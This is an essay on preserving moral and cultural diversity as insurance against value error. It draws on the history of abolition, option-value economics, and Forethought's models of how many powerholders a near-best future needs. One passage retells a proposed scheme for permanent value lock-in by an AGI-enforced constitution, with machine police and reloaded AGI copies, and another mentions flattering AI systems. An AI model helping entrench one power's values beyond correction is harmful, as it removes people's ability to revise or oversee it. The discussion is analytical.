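# Preserving moral and cultural diversity as a hedge against value error

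## Value error and the idea of keeping alternatives

People may be badly wrong about morality without knowing it. A proposed hedge is to preserve moral and cultural diversity by keeping many value systems, communities and AI systems in existence, so that a better view is still available if the dominant one turns out to be mistaken. A value system is the set of moral beliefs and priorities that a person or community lives by. A value error is a mistake about what is good or right, rather than about facts, and individuals, whole societies and AI systems can all make one.

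The defence of slavery is the standard example. Christopher Brown, a historian of the British Empire, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that slavery was the norm for most of history. Educated people gave reasons for it. Aristotle thought some people were slaves by nature, Roman Stoics taught that slavery bound the body but left the spirit free, and medieval Christians and Muslims thought it proper to enslave people of another faith. Brown infers from these defences that some people must have been questioning slavery. But before the eighteenth century, critics attacked particular practices, and no movement set out to end slavery everywhere. According to the historian Alec Ryrie's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (2015), the old consensus was that slavery was "a tolerable evil".

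The acceptance of slavery was corrected partly by people who already held another view and were still there to argue for it. In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote what Mueller, in *Protest, 1688*, calls the first organised protest against slavery in the Americas. They argued from the Golden Rule that nobody should buy people who had been carried off, since nobody would want to be carried off and sold themselves. One Quaker meeting found the question "of too great a weight for this meeting to determine", and the yearly meeting above it also declined to judge, but more Quakers took up the objection. In 1776 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting banned its members from owning slaves, and according to Teaching American History's *Protest of the Germantown Mennonites against Slavery*, Pennsylvania passed a Gradual Abolition Act four years later.

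This story doesn't show that moral diversity is enough to correct an error. Enslaved people had opposed their own enslavement all along, by escaping, revolting and founding free settlements in the backcountry, so the better view was always present, but the people who held it had no say. Elizabeth Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that people are more likely to correct a moral bias when everyone affected can take part in "experiments in living", John Stuart Mill's term for trying out ways of life. Brown finds slavery in some form across Europe, Africa, the Middle East and Asia, among peoples with very different religions and laws, and for thousands of years none of those differences produced an abolition movement.

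A movement to abolish slavery arose only once. 80,000 Hours, summarising Brown's argument, treats this as some evidence that abolition was a matter of chance, because if it had been inevitable, there should have been several independent movements that could have succeeded if others failed. Brown calls the outcome very unlikely, but grants that nobody can prove it. He also insists that ideals were not enough and that abolition had to look useful to important people. The surviving dissenters therefore made correction possible but did not guarantee it. If Brown is right about the odds, they were also very hard to replace.

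Congress passed the Corwin Amendment in 1861, hoping to prevent a civil war. Had the states ratified it, the amendment would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the matter. Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have been wrong and would have been unable to reverse it. They were risking lock-in, a state in which no one can change a set of values or institutions for a very long time. They would also have given up option value, the value of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before having to make it. A hedge is something one keeps, despite its drawbacks, because it will help if the main bet fails.

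### The argument in premises

1. We may be wrong about values.
2. We cannot yet tell where.
3. Some of the alternatives are impossible to rebuild once they are gone.
4. Keeping them costs less than the loss we should expect without them.

If all four hold, we should keep the alternatives.

Williams offers two arguments that we may be wrong. The inductive argument is that nearly every past society had grave moral blind spots yet was comfortable with its own conduct. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they still crucified people and kept slaves. The disjunctive argument is that small chances of error add up across many questions. If someone is 95% sure, on each of 15 independent questions (prisons, world poverty, abortion and so on), that present practice is not a moral catastrophe, the chance of being right on all 15 is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%.

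That number depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. Williams points out that many possible errors exclude each other, which raises the chance of at least one error. For example, a country cannot punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded each other, the chance would reach 75%. But moral beliefs also share underlying assumptions. If all of them rested on one bad assumption, the chance of any error would fall towards 5%, and the errors would occur together. Either way, confidence in each belief does not add up to confidence in the whole set.

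Someone who denies that there are moral truths will reject the first premise, and Williams says he is writing for people who accept that there are. The philosopher William MacAskill offers sceptics an alternative in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, published by Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to very capable AI. They can replace "the correct ethics" with what they would themselves think after ideal reflection. Another difficulty for this premise is that people sometimes agree because the reasons are good. The chance of error is then lower and there is less to insure against, so it is very important to distinguish this kind of agreement from agreement produced by shared exposure or pressure.

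Ordinary precautions are inadequate because we cannot tell where the error lies. A person unsure whether animals matter can stop eating them, but a country may be fighting too many foreign wars or too few, and no policy is safe against both errors. Money spent guarding against one error cannot be spent on another, and nobody can take precautions against an error that nobody has thought of. Williams concludes that a society should hedge against moral catastrophe in general. He recommends faster intellectual progress, so that people find mistakes sooner, and more flexibility to act on what they find, through savings, laws that expire unless renewed, and constitutions that later generations can amend.

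Williams's argument is related to the diversity argument but distinct from it. Williams wants good ideas to outcompete bad ones and eventually spread through the whole population, or at least the part that makes decisions. Someone who keeps diversity as a hedge wants the losing ideas to survive somewhere, in case the wrong side won. For the hedge argument, it is an open question whether living dissenters help a society find its mistakes. It is also unclear which differences to keep, because if nobody knows where the error is, it is hard to say whose customs contain the remedy.

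The premise about rebuilding is true only of some things. A doctrine in a library can find new followers after centuries, but a way of life that depends on habits, apprenticeship and a spoken language probably cannot. Studying the loss of languages is the natural way to test how far this is true.

Most of the problems concern the premise about the downsides of keeping alternatives. Numerical models can make the hedge look very valuable or nearly worthless, depending on how likely people are to rediscover a lost view anyway. Some dissenting communities harm their own members, and intolerant movements use toleration to end it. The more independent groups have access to dangerous technology, the more likely it is that one of them will use it, and having a variety of AI systems may carry the same risk. The four premises also assume that a society would notice the better view and be able to switch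 to it. The slavery case suggests that this can take a century even when the argument is simple.

### From moral diversity to viatopia

In *The Advantages of Moral Diversity*, Amélie Oksenberg Rorty (1992) argued that people are better off, practically and morally, living among others whose working values and priorities differ from their own. Her defence of diversity had little to do with insurance against value error. She accepted that unchecked diversity ends in chaos, but answered that people can cooperate while disagreeing about why they do so, and that a community does well to leave some of its principles ambiguous. This bears on the premise about the burden of preserving diversity. If living together requires shared habits and institutions but no shared justification for them, that burden is smaller than it looks.

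MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) applied the idea to a much longer timescale. His central worry was that one value system could come to dominate the world and then persist because it had no competitors left. As an ideal he proposed the long reflection, a stable period, perhaps of many centuries, in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Until then he favoured more cultural and political experiment, and even international norms, modelled on antitrust law, to stop any one country from growing too populous. He acknowledged a difficulty he called the lock-in paradox, which is that people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

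The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, thought that trying to prevent value lock-in might cause it. A central power strong enough to limit competition between nations and protect a centuries-long debate would also be strong enough to fix its own values in place. Hanson guessed that unrestrained competition might also make values converge, but much more slowly. He also doubted that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past. This is a serious objection, and MacAskill's later work reduces the problem without removing it. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill used "lock-out" to mean fixing an open-ended process in place rather than an outcome. His examples were the US Constitution at its best and a ban on settling other star systems before 2100, which somebody would still have to enforce.

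MacAskill's more recent term is viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as an intermediate state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares such a society to a teenager who gets a good education without having a career in mind. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims at it, and with the piecemeal approach of solving whatever problem is most urgent. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia.

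MacAskill's 2025 description of viatopia includes the flourishing of many moral points of view. His 2026 list, which he calls provisional, includes "preserving optionality" and better conditions for reflection and debate, but no longer names a plurality of moral views. This small difference matters for the hedge because a society could preserve its options without preserving moral diversity. A population that agreed about everything might keep its options formally open, with good archives and an amendable constitution, but have nobody who wanted to use them.

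### What advanced AI changes

So far nobody has managed to lock in very much. Rulers die, their successors want other things, and institutions drift from their founders' purposes. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI could remove these limits. He relies on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any mental work a human can.)

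In MacAskill's retelling, their mechanism works as follows. Suppose a single power or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. It puts the police and the military, by now largely machines, under that constitution, and has them stop anyone from building machines loyal to something else. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no one disaster can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check whether they have strayed. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever a dispute arose about the US Constitution. Two rival powers could bind themselves by treaty in much the same way if each could verify what the other's machines would obey.

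Hanson had objected that immortality does not produce stable values, since firms, cities and nations can outlive any person and still change what they value, and old software degrades. The reloading step is a fair reply, because the judge is a copy that has had no chance to drift. It does not address his other doubt, about whether any one power would ever get that far ahead. The scheme also assumes that its builders can reliably give an AGI the goal they intend, which is an unsolved problem. MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

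Values could become locked in without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works similarly. If most future minds are AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, each generation could pass its values on to the next. New dissenters would then stop appearing, even if no one suppressed dissent.

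Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define global value lock-in as a shift from a state in which many different values could still prevail to one in which only a few could, and no powerful actor is likely to adopt any others. By this definition, a world could be locked in even if dissenting villages were left undisturbed. Diversity among people without influence preserves an alternative, as it did in Germantown, but it prevents lock-in only if some of those people can eventually get powerful actors to listen.

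### Hedging, intrinsic value and rights

Two other arguments for diversity often accompany the hedging argument, but they support different policies. The first is that diversity is good in itself. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) starts from Aquinas's idea that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels are not therefore better than an angel and a stone. After reviewing the literature and three thought experiments of their own, Baum and Owe conclude that many kinds of diversity have some intrinsic value, though perhaps little compared with other values, and they call some of these findings tentative. Their conclusions therefore give only weak support to expensive policies. The second argument is that people have a right to live as they see fit, whether or not their way of life is useful to anyone else.

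Baum and Owe discuss a case from the philosopher Neil Levy that helps to separate the three. An "assimilation machine" painlessly turns members of a disadvantaged minority culture into members of the majority, and they step into it willingly. If diversity is good in itself, something of value has been lost. If what matters is the right to choose how to live, nobody has grounds for complaint, provided the choice was free and informed. On the hedging view, the loss could be very serious if the culture held a moral outlook found nowhere else, but almost negligible if its outlook was a near copy of one that thrives elsewhere.

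The hedging case is also the only one of the three that weakens as people learn. If it became clear that a value system was entirely wrong, it would be worth almost nothing as insurance, though its followers would have the same rights as before. Conversely, a community may be the last to hold an outlook that the rest of the world could one day need, while its young people want to leave. Hedging gives outsiders a reason to make staying attractive, with money, land or legal protection. It also gives them a motive to make leaving hard, but the members' right to leave must take priority.

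## Calculating what variety is worth

Suppose a society divides its resources between two value systems, each with a 50% chance of being right, and its score is the share it spends on the right one. If it spends everything on one system, it has an equal chance of scoring 1 or 0, so its expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances) is 0.5. If it splits its resources evenly, it scores 0.5 whichever system is right, so the expected value stays the same and only the variance, the spread of possible results, falls.

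Someone who dreads total failure might give up some expected value for lower variance, but someone who cares only about expected value should not. To show that variety raises expected value, a defender of the hedge must also show either that resources spent on the right view have diminishing returns or that people can learn more and move their resources.

Diminishing returns mean that the first resources do more good than later ones. Suppose the value achieved is the square root of the share that goes to the right view. The even split then scores about 0.71, while backing one view still scores 0.5. But nobody knows whether moral value follows this curve. Returns could increase instead, because a good society might need a critical mass of people, courts and schools before it works at all. If value is the square of the share, the even split scores only 0.25, and hedging is a mistake.

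Even with the square-root curve, the best split is rarely even. If one view has a 90% chance of being right, the best plan gives the other about 1.2% of the resources and raises expected value from 0.900 to 0.906. Diminishing returns therefore support small reserves for unlikely views, but not treating all views equally.

### Learning before an irreversible choice

Learning can justify a much larger hedge, even when value is proportional to resources. Suppose the society keeps both value systems and has a chance r of learning which is right before it has to commit. If it learns, it puts everything into the right one and scores 1; otherwise, it has to guess and scores 0.5 on average. Keeping both is then worth r + (1 − r)/2. At r = 0.4 this is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for choosing now, so the society could give up as much as 0.2, a fifth of everything at stake, to keep both.

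This reasoning comes from the economics of irreversible choices. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness without knowing how much people will value it in the future, when development can be delayed but not reversed. They showed that if planners will learn more over time, preservation has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value, even for planners who don't mind risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often.

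Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the road is worth 6, and the forest will turn out to be worth either 10 or 0, with equal chances. The forest's average worth is 5, so a planner who compares averages builds the road. But suppose the planner will know the forest's worth next year and would lose nothing by waiting. Waiting brings 10 half the time (keep the forest) and 6 the other half (build the road), which averages 8, or 2 more than building the road now.

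According to the OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn. The OECD adds that spending can also be irreversible, as when it buys a fishing fleet that has no other use. This weakens the case for hedging on values, because a society that builds schools and courts for a value system cannot recover the money if the system proves worthless. According to a later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the preference for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but it fails when people are very unwilling to shift benefits between the present and the future.

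Abandoning a value system is like clearing the forest only if nobody can bring the system back. Let d be the chance that people would recover the lost view once they needed it. The benefit of having kept it then falls from r/2 to (r/2) × (1 − d). With r at 0.4 and d at 0.9, the hedge is worth 0.02 instead of 0.2. Here r is the chance that a society both finds out that the other view is right and acts on it. Even the Philadelphia Quakers took 88 years to switch after the Germantown protest. If a society has a 40% chance of finding out but only a one in four chance of then switching, r is 0.1 and the hedge is worth at most 0.05.

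### Counting independent alternatives

With more than two value systems, the value of variety depends on how independent their chances of being right are. Suppose the dominant view lacks some moral insight, and each of ten small communities has a 10% chance of having it. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten lack the insight is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one has it. Now suppose the ten communities descend from two founding traditions, and everyone within a tradition believes much the same things. Then there are only two independent chances, and the probability that at least one community has the insight falls to 19%. The ten communities are only as diverse as two wholly distinct ones, so their effective number is two.

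An eleventh community would add nothing if it came from one of those two traditions, but would raise the 19% to 27% if it came from a third, unrelated one. Anyone who can fund only one more community should therefore look for the least familiar one, even if it is small.

A 10% chance per community may also be too high. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a draft in which Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue that a society gains when some people develop unusual moral visions, although most of these visions will be mistaken. If each community has only a 1% chance of holding the insight, ten independent communities give a chance just under 10%, and it takes 230 to reach 90%. Almost all the views in such a large hedge would be wrong, or at least no better than the dominant one.

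### Forethought's model of powerholders

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) applies the same reasoning to the people who might share power after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own development and much else. It defines "powerholders" as people with a real share in deciding how the future goes, and examines how many there should be if the aim is a near-best future.

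The main model, which Forethought credits to MacAskill, has three types of powerholder. Bodhisattvas, named after the Buddhist figures who work for the good of all beings, are strongly motivated to pursue the correct values. In the example, they want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. Rivals want the same distant resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. Easygoers want a pleasant life for humanity in the Milky Way and care little about anything farther away.

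The powerholders then auction off space. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, while distant galaxies stay cheap, so the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant ones. Because nearly all the resources are far away, Forethought scores the future by the bodhisattvas' share of what the two committed groups own, B/(R + B), where B is the number of bodhisattvas and R the number of rivals.

The expected score follows in two steps. Let p be the proportion of bodhisattvas in the population, q the proportion of rivals, and N the number of powerholders, who are a random sample of that population. The chance that the sample contains nobody of either type is (1 − p − q)^N, and in that case the score is about zero. If it contains at least one, each committed person is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q), so that is also the share the bodhisattvas can expect. Putting the steps together:

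expected value = [1 − (1 − p − q)^N] × p/(p + q)

If 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival, the results are as follows.

| Number of powerholders | Expected share of the best possible value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

At first, each extra powerholder raises the chance that the group includes a bodhisattva. Once the group almost certainly includes somebody so committed, extra people only bring the actual split closer to its average.

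Nobody knows the true proportions. Forethought multiplies three rough estimates: between 0.1% and 50% of people have a strong enough commitment to doing good, between 10% and 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and between 1% and 100% of those start from the right intuitions. The product ranges from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million. Because that range is so wide, the averaged curve has no sharp bend. Each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds roughly the same amount of value, up to somewhere between 100,000 and a million people. The low end of the estimated proportion depends partly on how readily people converge on the right view. People with different worldviews already agree on goods like health and autonomy, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* does not accept this as a strong reason for optimism.

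The number of rivals matters as much. If rivals make up 1% of people while bodhisattvas stay at 1 in 10,000, the expected value never rises above about 1%, a level it reaches with a few hundred powerholders. Forethought concedes that a few devoted bodhisattvas don't help much if more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals.

On average, 1 powerholder in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, whatever the size of the group. A small random group is more likely to contain no bodhisattvas, but it is also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of them, and the two effects cancel out. If the powerholders divided space equally and each used their own portion, the expected value would be 0.01% in every row of the table. The whole rise to 50% comes from the auction, where the first bodhisattva can buy an enormous amount of space that nobody else much wants, and the second adds far less. This is another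 case of diminishing returns, here to the number of people who are right.

The model also assigns almost no value to a future run by easygoers alone. This fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's view in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) that a near-best future is very unlikely unless people try hard to bring it about. A reader who thinks a happy Milky Way would already achieve most of what matters will find little in the table to worry about.

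### Whether moral trade works

Everything above 0.01% depends on moral trade, which *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". For example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and likes meat. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it, though neither has changed their mind.

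Direct opponents can trade too. In Ord's other example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two gifts would largely cancel out, so they both give to Oxfam instead. In 2012 a website called Repledge tried to organise such swaps between Republican and Democratic donors, but it closed before any took place, presumably over unresolved legal questions. Websites did help voters in different states swap votes during the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections. In 2000, for example, a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. A federal appeals court later upheld the practice.

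Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is avoiding meat. She can check occasionally, or insure against cheating by having him put down a deposit. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway, which no contract can settle and Paul may not know himself. The auction in Forethought's model largely avoids this difficulty, because a bodhisattva who buys a galaxy receives it directly. But ownership would have to stay secure across enormous distances and for a very long time, and nobody has shown how to ensure that.

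Trade between people with different moral views may also fail to improve the world. Ord accepts that a moral trade is only sure to be better by the standards of the people who make it, and that it could be worse for others or worse on the correct moral view. Some people might even start doing things that others find wrong in the hope of being paid to stop. He thinks the gains will usually outweigh these harms because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. That assumption is easier to accept in everyday cases than in the hedge argument, which starts from the possibility that nearly everyone is badly wrong about something. Two slaveholders with different religious views could have made a trade that satisfied them both, while the people they owned had nothing to bargain with.

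### Goods that everyone values a little

Devoted people may be unnecessary if the rest can cooperate to fund moral public goods, which are things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as poverty relief in distant countries. The term comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, but Milton Friedman had described the problem of funding them in 1962. Poverty distressed him, and he would benefit equally from its relief whoever paid for it, so he might be willing to pay only if everyone else did.

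Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill theirs with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everybody values a little. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations, so acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they all agree to switch, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of happy civilisations, which they value a thousand times as much as what they gave up.

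Suppose a unit of the shared good is worth m times as much to each person as a unit of their private good. A person who spends one unit privately gains 1. If N people each spend a unit on the shared good, each of them gains m × N. The agreement leaves everyone at least as well off when N is at least 1/m, which is 1,000 people in this example. Forethought guesses that m is between one in a million and 1, with each order of magnitude equally likely, and so estimates that the benefits of adding powerholders keep growing until there are about a million of them.

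Each person would most like to keep their own simulations while everyone else switches, so everyone is tempted to cheat. Forethought found this problem surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts, even assuming very advanced technology, because people might alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good and owed nothing towards it. It therefore recommends spreading power widely under a government that can tax, and warns against a world of millions of independent polities. The same problem applies to preserving diversity through many self-governing communities.

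The result also depends on what people want. Today most people give a fairly fixed fraction of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If that continues, making shared goods cheaper won't change how much anyone spends on them. Sharing power can also reduce spending on shared goods. Suppose everyone wants 10 units for themselves and would give away the rest. With 1,000 units in total, a dictator would give away 990, while a hundred people with equal shares would give away nothing.

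Agreement also doesn't guarantee a good choice. Forethought gives the example of nationalists who value their country's benefit a hundred times as much as the universal good. A billion of them would do better by their own standards to cooperate with each other than with all ten billion people on Earth. People could also join together to fund something bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. And if people's values had nothing in common, no such agreement would be possible. The group ends up with whatever its members already share, so this argument is more direct support for sharing power than for keeping value systems different.

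### Reflection and resemblance

Powerholders might also reason better if they have equals who can tell them they are wrong. A dictator may hear only from people who depend on him. Forethought guesses that most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred, or from having several groups instead of one uniform group. The benefit disappears if the powerholders listen to friends and flattering AI systems instead of each other.

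A powerholder with a rare value system could also develop the best case for it and present it to the others. Forethought thinks this benefit continues up to about 10,000 powerholders. Beyond that, the group would probably include somebody willing to have superintelligent AI make the best case for every known value system and invent millions of new ones. If this search worked, the chance of rediscovery, d, would rise close to 1, and living communities would lose most of their value as insurance. The AI would still need good records of how people had lived, and it would have to recognise an insight that no living person was defending.

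All these estimates assume that the powerholders differ from each other as much as randomly chosen living people do. Forethought calls this a major limitation, especially for small groups, because people who seize power together tend to come from the same company or government. If 10,000 powerholders were so alike that they amounted to 100 independent ones, the 43% in the table would fall to 1%.

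Combining the benefits, Forethought puts the best number of powerholders between 10,000 and a million. The lower figure comes from a version of the model that includes a few people who would destroy everything. Forethought's overall best guess is higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of person who tends to seize it. The exact numbers deserve little weight. A more robust result is that most of the loss occurs when very few people hold power. In these models, cutting the number of powerholders from a billion to a million does little harm, but cutting it from a million to ten is a disaster, so Forethought worries more about coups than about rising wealth inequality.

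### The confident believer

To someone sure of their own values, preserving the alternatives looks wasteful, and the arithmetic partly supports them. If c is their confidence in their own view and r is the chance that they learn something, keeping a rival view available is worth r × (1 − c), because it helps only if they learn something and were wrong. With r at 0.4, the hedge is worth 0.2 to someone who is evenly divided, 0.04 to someone 90% sure and 0.004 to someone 99% sure.

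Those figures also assume that what people learn is conclusive, but moral evidence seldom is. Suppose the evidence points to the right view 80% of the time. Someone evenly divided between two views should follow it. Someone who began 90% sure of one view should still be 69% sure of it after contrary evidence. They wouldn't switch, so keeping the alternative is worth nothing to them.

The best reply is that people can feel certain about a moral question and still be wrong, as defenders of slavery were. If people who feel 99% sure about contested moral questions have been right only 70% of the time, then 70% is the figure to use, and the hedge is worth 0.12, thirty times its value at 99%. No one has a reliable record of how often moral certainty has been justified, but 99% would be surprising given the history.

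Moral trade offers a reply that doesn't require doubt. Victoria can be certain about animals and still gain from her bargain with Paul. The bodhisattvas in Forethought's model have no doubts either. One who didn't know who would end up in charge should much prefer 10,000 random powerholders to a single random one, because the expected value is 43% instead of 0.01%. But if she could take all the power herself, she would expect 100%. The argument therefore works on people who think they might lose a struggle for power. Someone who is certain and about to win could be persuaded to share power only if she began to doubt her values or thought that taking power this way would be wrong.

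Another objection is that minority views may change nothing. If a community has nothing to trade and nobody with power will ever listen to it, r stays at zero, and preserving the community adds nothing to expected value in any of these calculations. For the hedge to work, someone also has to give such communities their own resources or a way to be heard.

MacAskill has proposed a moral view on which even a ruler who was certain of their values would want a kind of variety. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which grew out of his joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, starts from a problem for theories on which a world's value depends only on how well off its inhabitants are. Suppose a vast population of very different people all have excellent lives, some slightly better than others. Raising everyone to the level of the best-off person would improve the world. Replacing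 them all with identical copies of that person would then leave everyone exactly as well off, so on these theories the world of copies is better than the original, varied one. MacAskill finds this very hard to accept.

On the saturation view, each additional experience adds less value if very similar experiences already exist, and the total value from any one kind has an upper limit. Suppose, for example, that n similar lives are together worth n/(1 + n). Ten near-copies are then worth 0.91, while ten wholly different lives are worth 0.5 each, or 5 in all. In the version MacAskill favours, the effect is tiny until there are many near-copies, so the view matters much more for a future full of digital minds than for whether a particular culture survives this century.

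Variety of experience is also different from variety of values. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises the saturation view for treating possible experiences as a map that somebody could measure and score. It argues that people discover what is worth caring about by living their own lives. A ruler with such a map could create millions of different kinds of happy life while permitting only one value system, and there might then be nobody left who could tell if the map were wrong.

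## When disagreement improves moral inquiry

Preserving alternative values does little for a society that never learns it needs them. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that diversity itself helps people learn. He thought that people need "different experiments of living" as well as different opinions because they are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths. They should therefore test the worth of a way of life in practice. He expected only a few people's experiments to improve on custom, and he excluded conduct that harms others from the freedom to experiment.

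It is not obvious what such an experiment tests. In a 1991 article that Schliesser (2024) discusses in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, Elizabeth Anderson takes Mill's life as the model case. Mill's father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges actions by the happiness they produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, this education had not prepared him for life, and at twenty he suffered a "mental crisis". Bentham's theory offered him no remedy, and Anderson counts that against it. In her view, a conception of the good passes the test if the person living by it finds it compelling and can use it to understand both the crisis and the recovery. This evidence comes from a single life, and other people cannot easily check it.

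Muldoon (2015), in *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, treats Mill's experiments as collective. Groups of people with different values try out ways of living together over long periods, and so test ideas about justice as well as the good life. Muldoon thinks this process can justify a political culture even if its members share no reasons for supporting it, because they can reject the consensus and try something else.

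Some collective experiments are poor tests. Schliesser describes New Lanark, the mill village that the industrialist Robert Owen ran in the early nineteenth century. Owen housed and educated his workers, delayed child labour and made a large profit. He announced that the experiment had proved his principles for all times and places, but he did not share his data or methods. He also had the villagers taught his principles from an early age, so their approval would have been weak evidence that the principles were right. Approval is weak evidence in any community that raises its children to believe in it, unless they can see how other people live and are free to leave.

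In *Moral Experiments*, Popper and Hänni (2023) consider smaller tests, in which someone does something partly to find out whether it is wrong. Suppose you usually lie when a friend wears an unflattering dress, but this time you tell her the truth. She is a little hurt, exactly as you predicted, yet you don't feel that you have wronged her. You may have learned something about honesty that you might not have learned by imagining the case. In one small study they cite, people chose between a shock for one mouse and shocks for five. Those who believed the choice was real were more willing to shock the one than those who only imagined it.

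A moral experiment is informative only if the act has a real chance of turning out to be wrong. The experimenter bears that risk, while everyone else also learns from the result. Popper and Hänni therefore expect people to experiment too little, and want society to reward moral pioneers and punish their mistakes lightly. Their proposal is hard to accept when the harm falls on someone else, and Mill's harm principle would rule out many such cases.

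### The "diversity trumps ability" theorem

These arguments don't say how much a group gains from having members who think differently. The social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page tried to prove a result about this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their model, a problem is a set of possible states, some better than others, and a problem solver is a rule for moving from one state to another. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, lists what the theorem assumes. In words:

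- All solvers rank the states in the same way, with no ties and one best state.
- No solver ever moves to a worse state, and a second attempt by the same solver gets no further than the first.
- Every solver, including the best one, sometimes fails to reach the best state.
- From every state except the best, at least one solver can find an improvement.
- A single solver has the highest average score.
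- The members of a group take turns improving the current state, and stop when none of them can improve it.
- There are unlimited copies of every solver.

According to the theorem, with probability one, there are numbers N and N₁ such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers outperforms a group made up of the N₁ individually best solvers from a separate draw of N.

Romaniega gives an example with four states and three solvers.

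| Starting state | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

If all four starting states are equally likely, solver 1 averages 0.75, and solvers 2 and 3 average about 0.69 each. A hundred copies of solver 1 still average 0.75, because they all get stuck at b. But solvers 1 and 2 working together always reach d. From a, solver 1 moves to b, solver 2 moves from b to c, and solver 1 then reaches d.

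Solver 3 is exactly as able as solver 2 and also differs from solver 1, but it adds nothing to solver 1 because both get stuck at b. A new member helps a group by being able to move on from the places where the others are stuck. Solvers 2 and 3 together reach at least c from every start and average 0.81, so Romaniega is mistaken in remarking that no group without solver 1 can outperform it in this example.

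### The simulation and its critics

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, and *Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) describes one version. The problem is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A solver is an ordered list of three different step lengths from 1 to 12, which gives 1,320 possible solvers. For example, a solver with steps of 3, 8 and 2 that starts at point 1987 first checks point 1990, which has a lower value, so it stays where it is. It then checks 1995, which has a higher value, and moves there. Every point it can check from 1995 has a lower value, so it stops.

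In another version, the steps run up to 20 and there are 6,840 solvers. Hong and Page scored each solver by its average result over all starting points and found that ten solvers drawn at random did better as a group than the ten with the highest scores.

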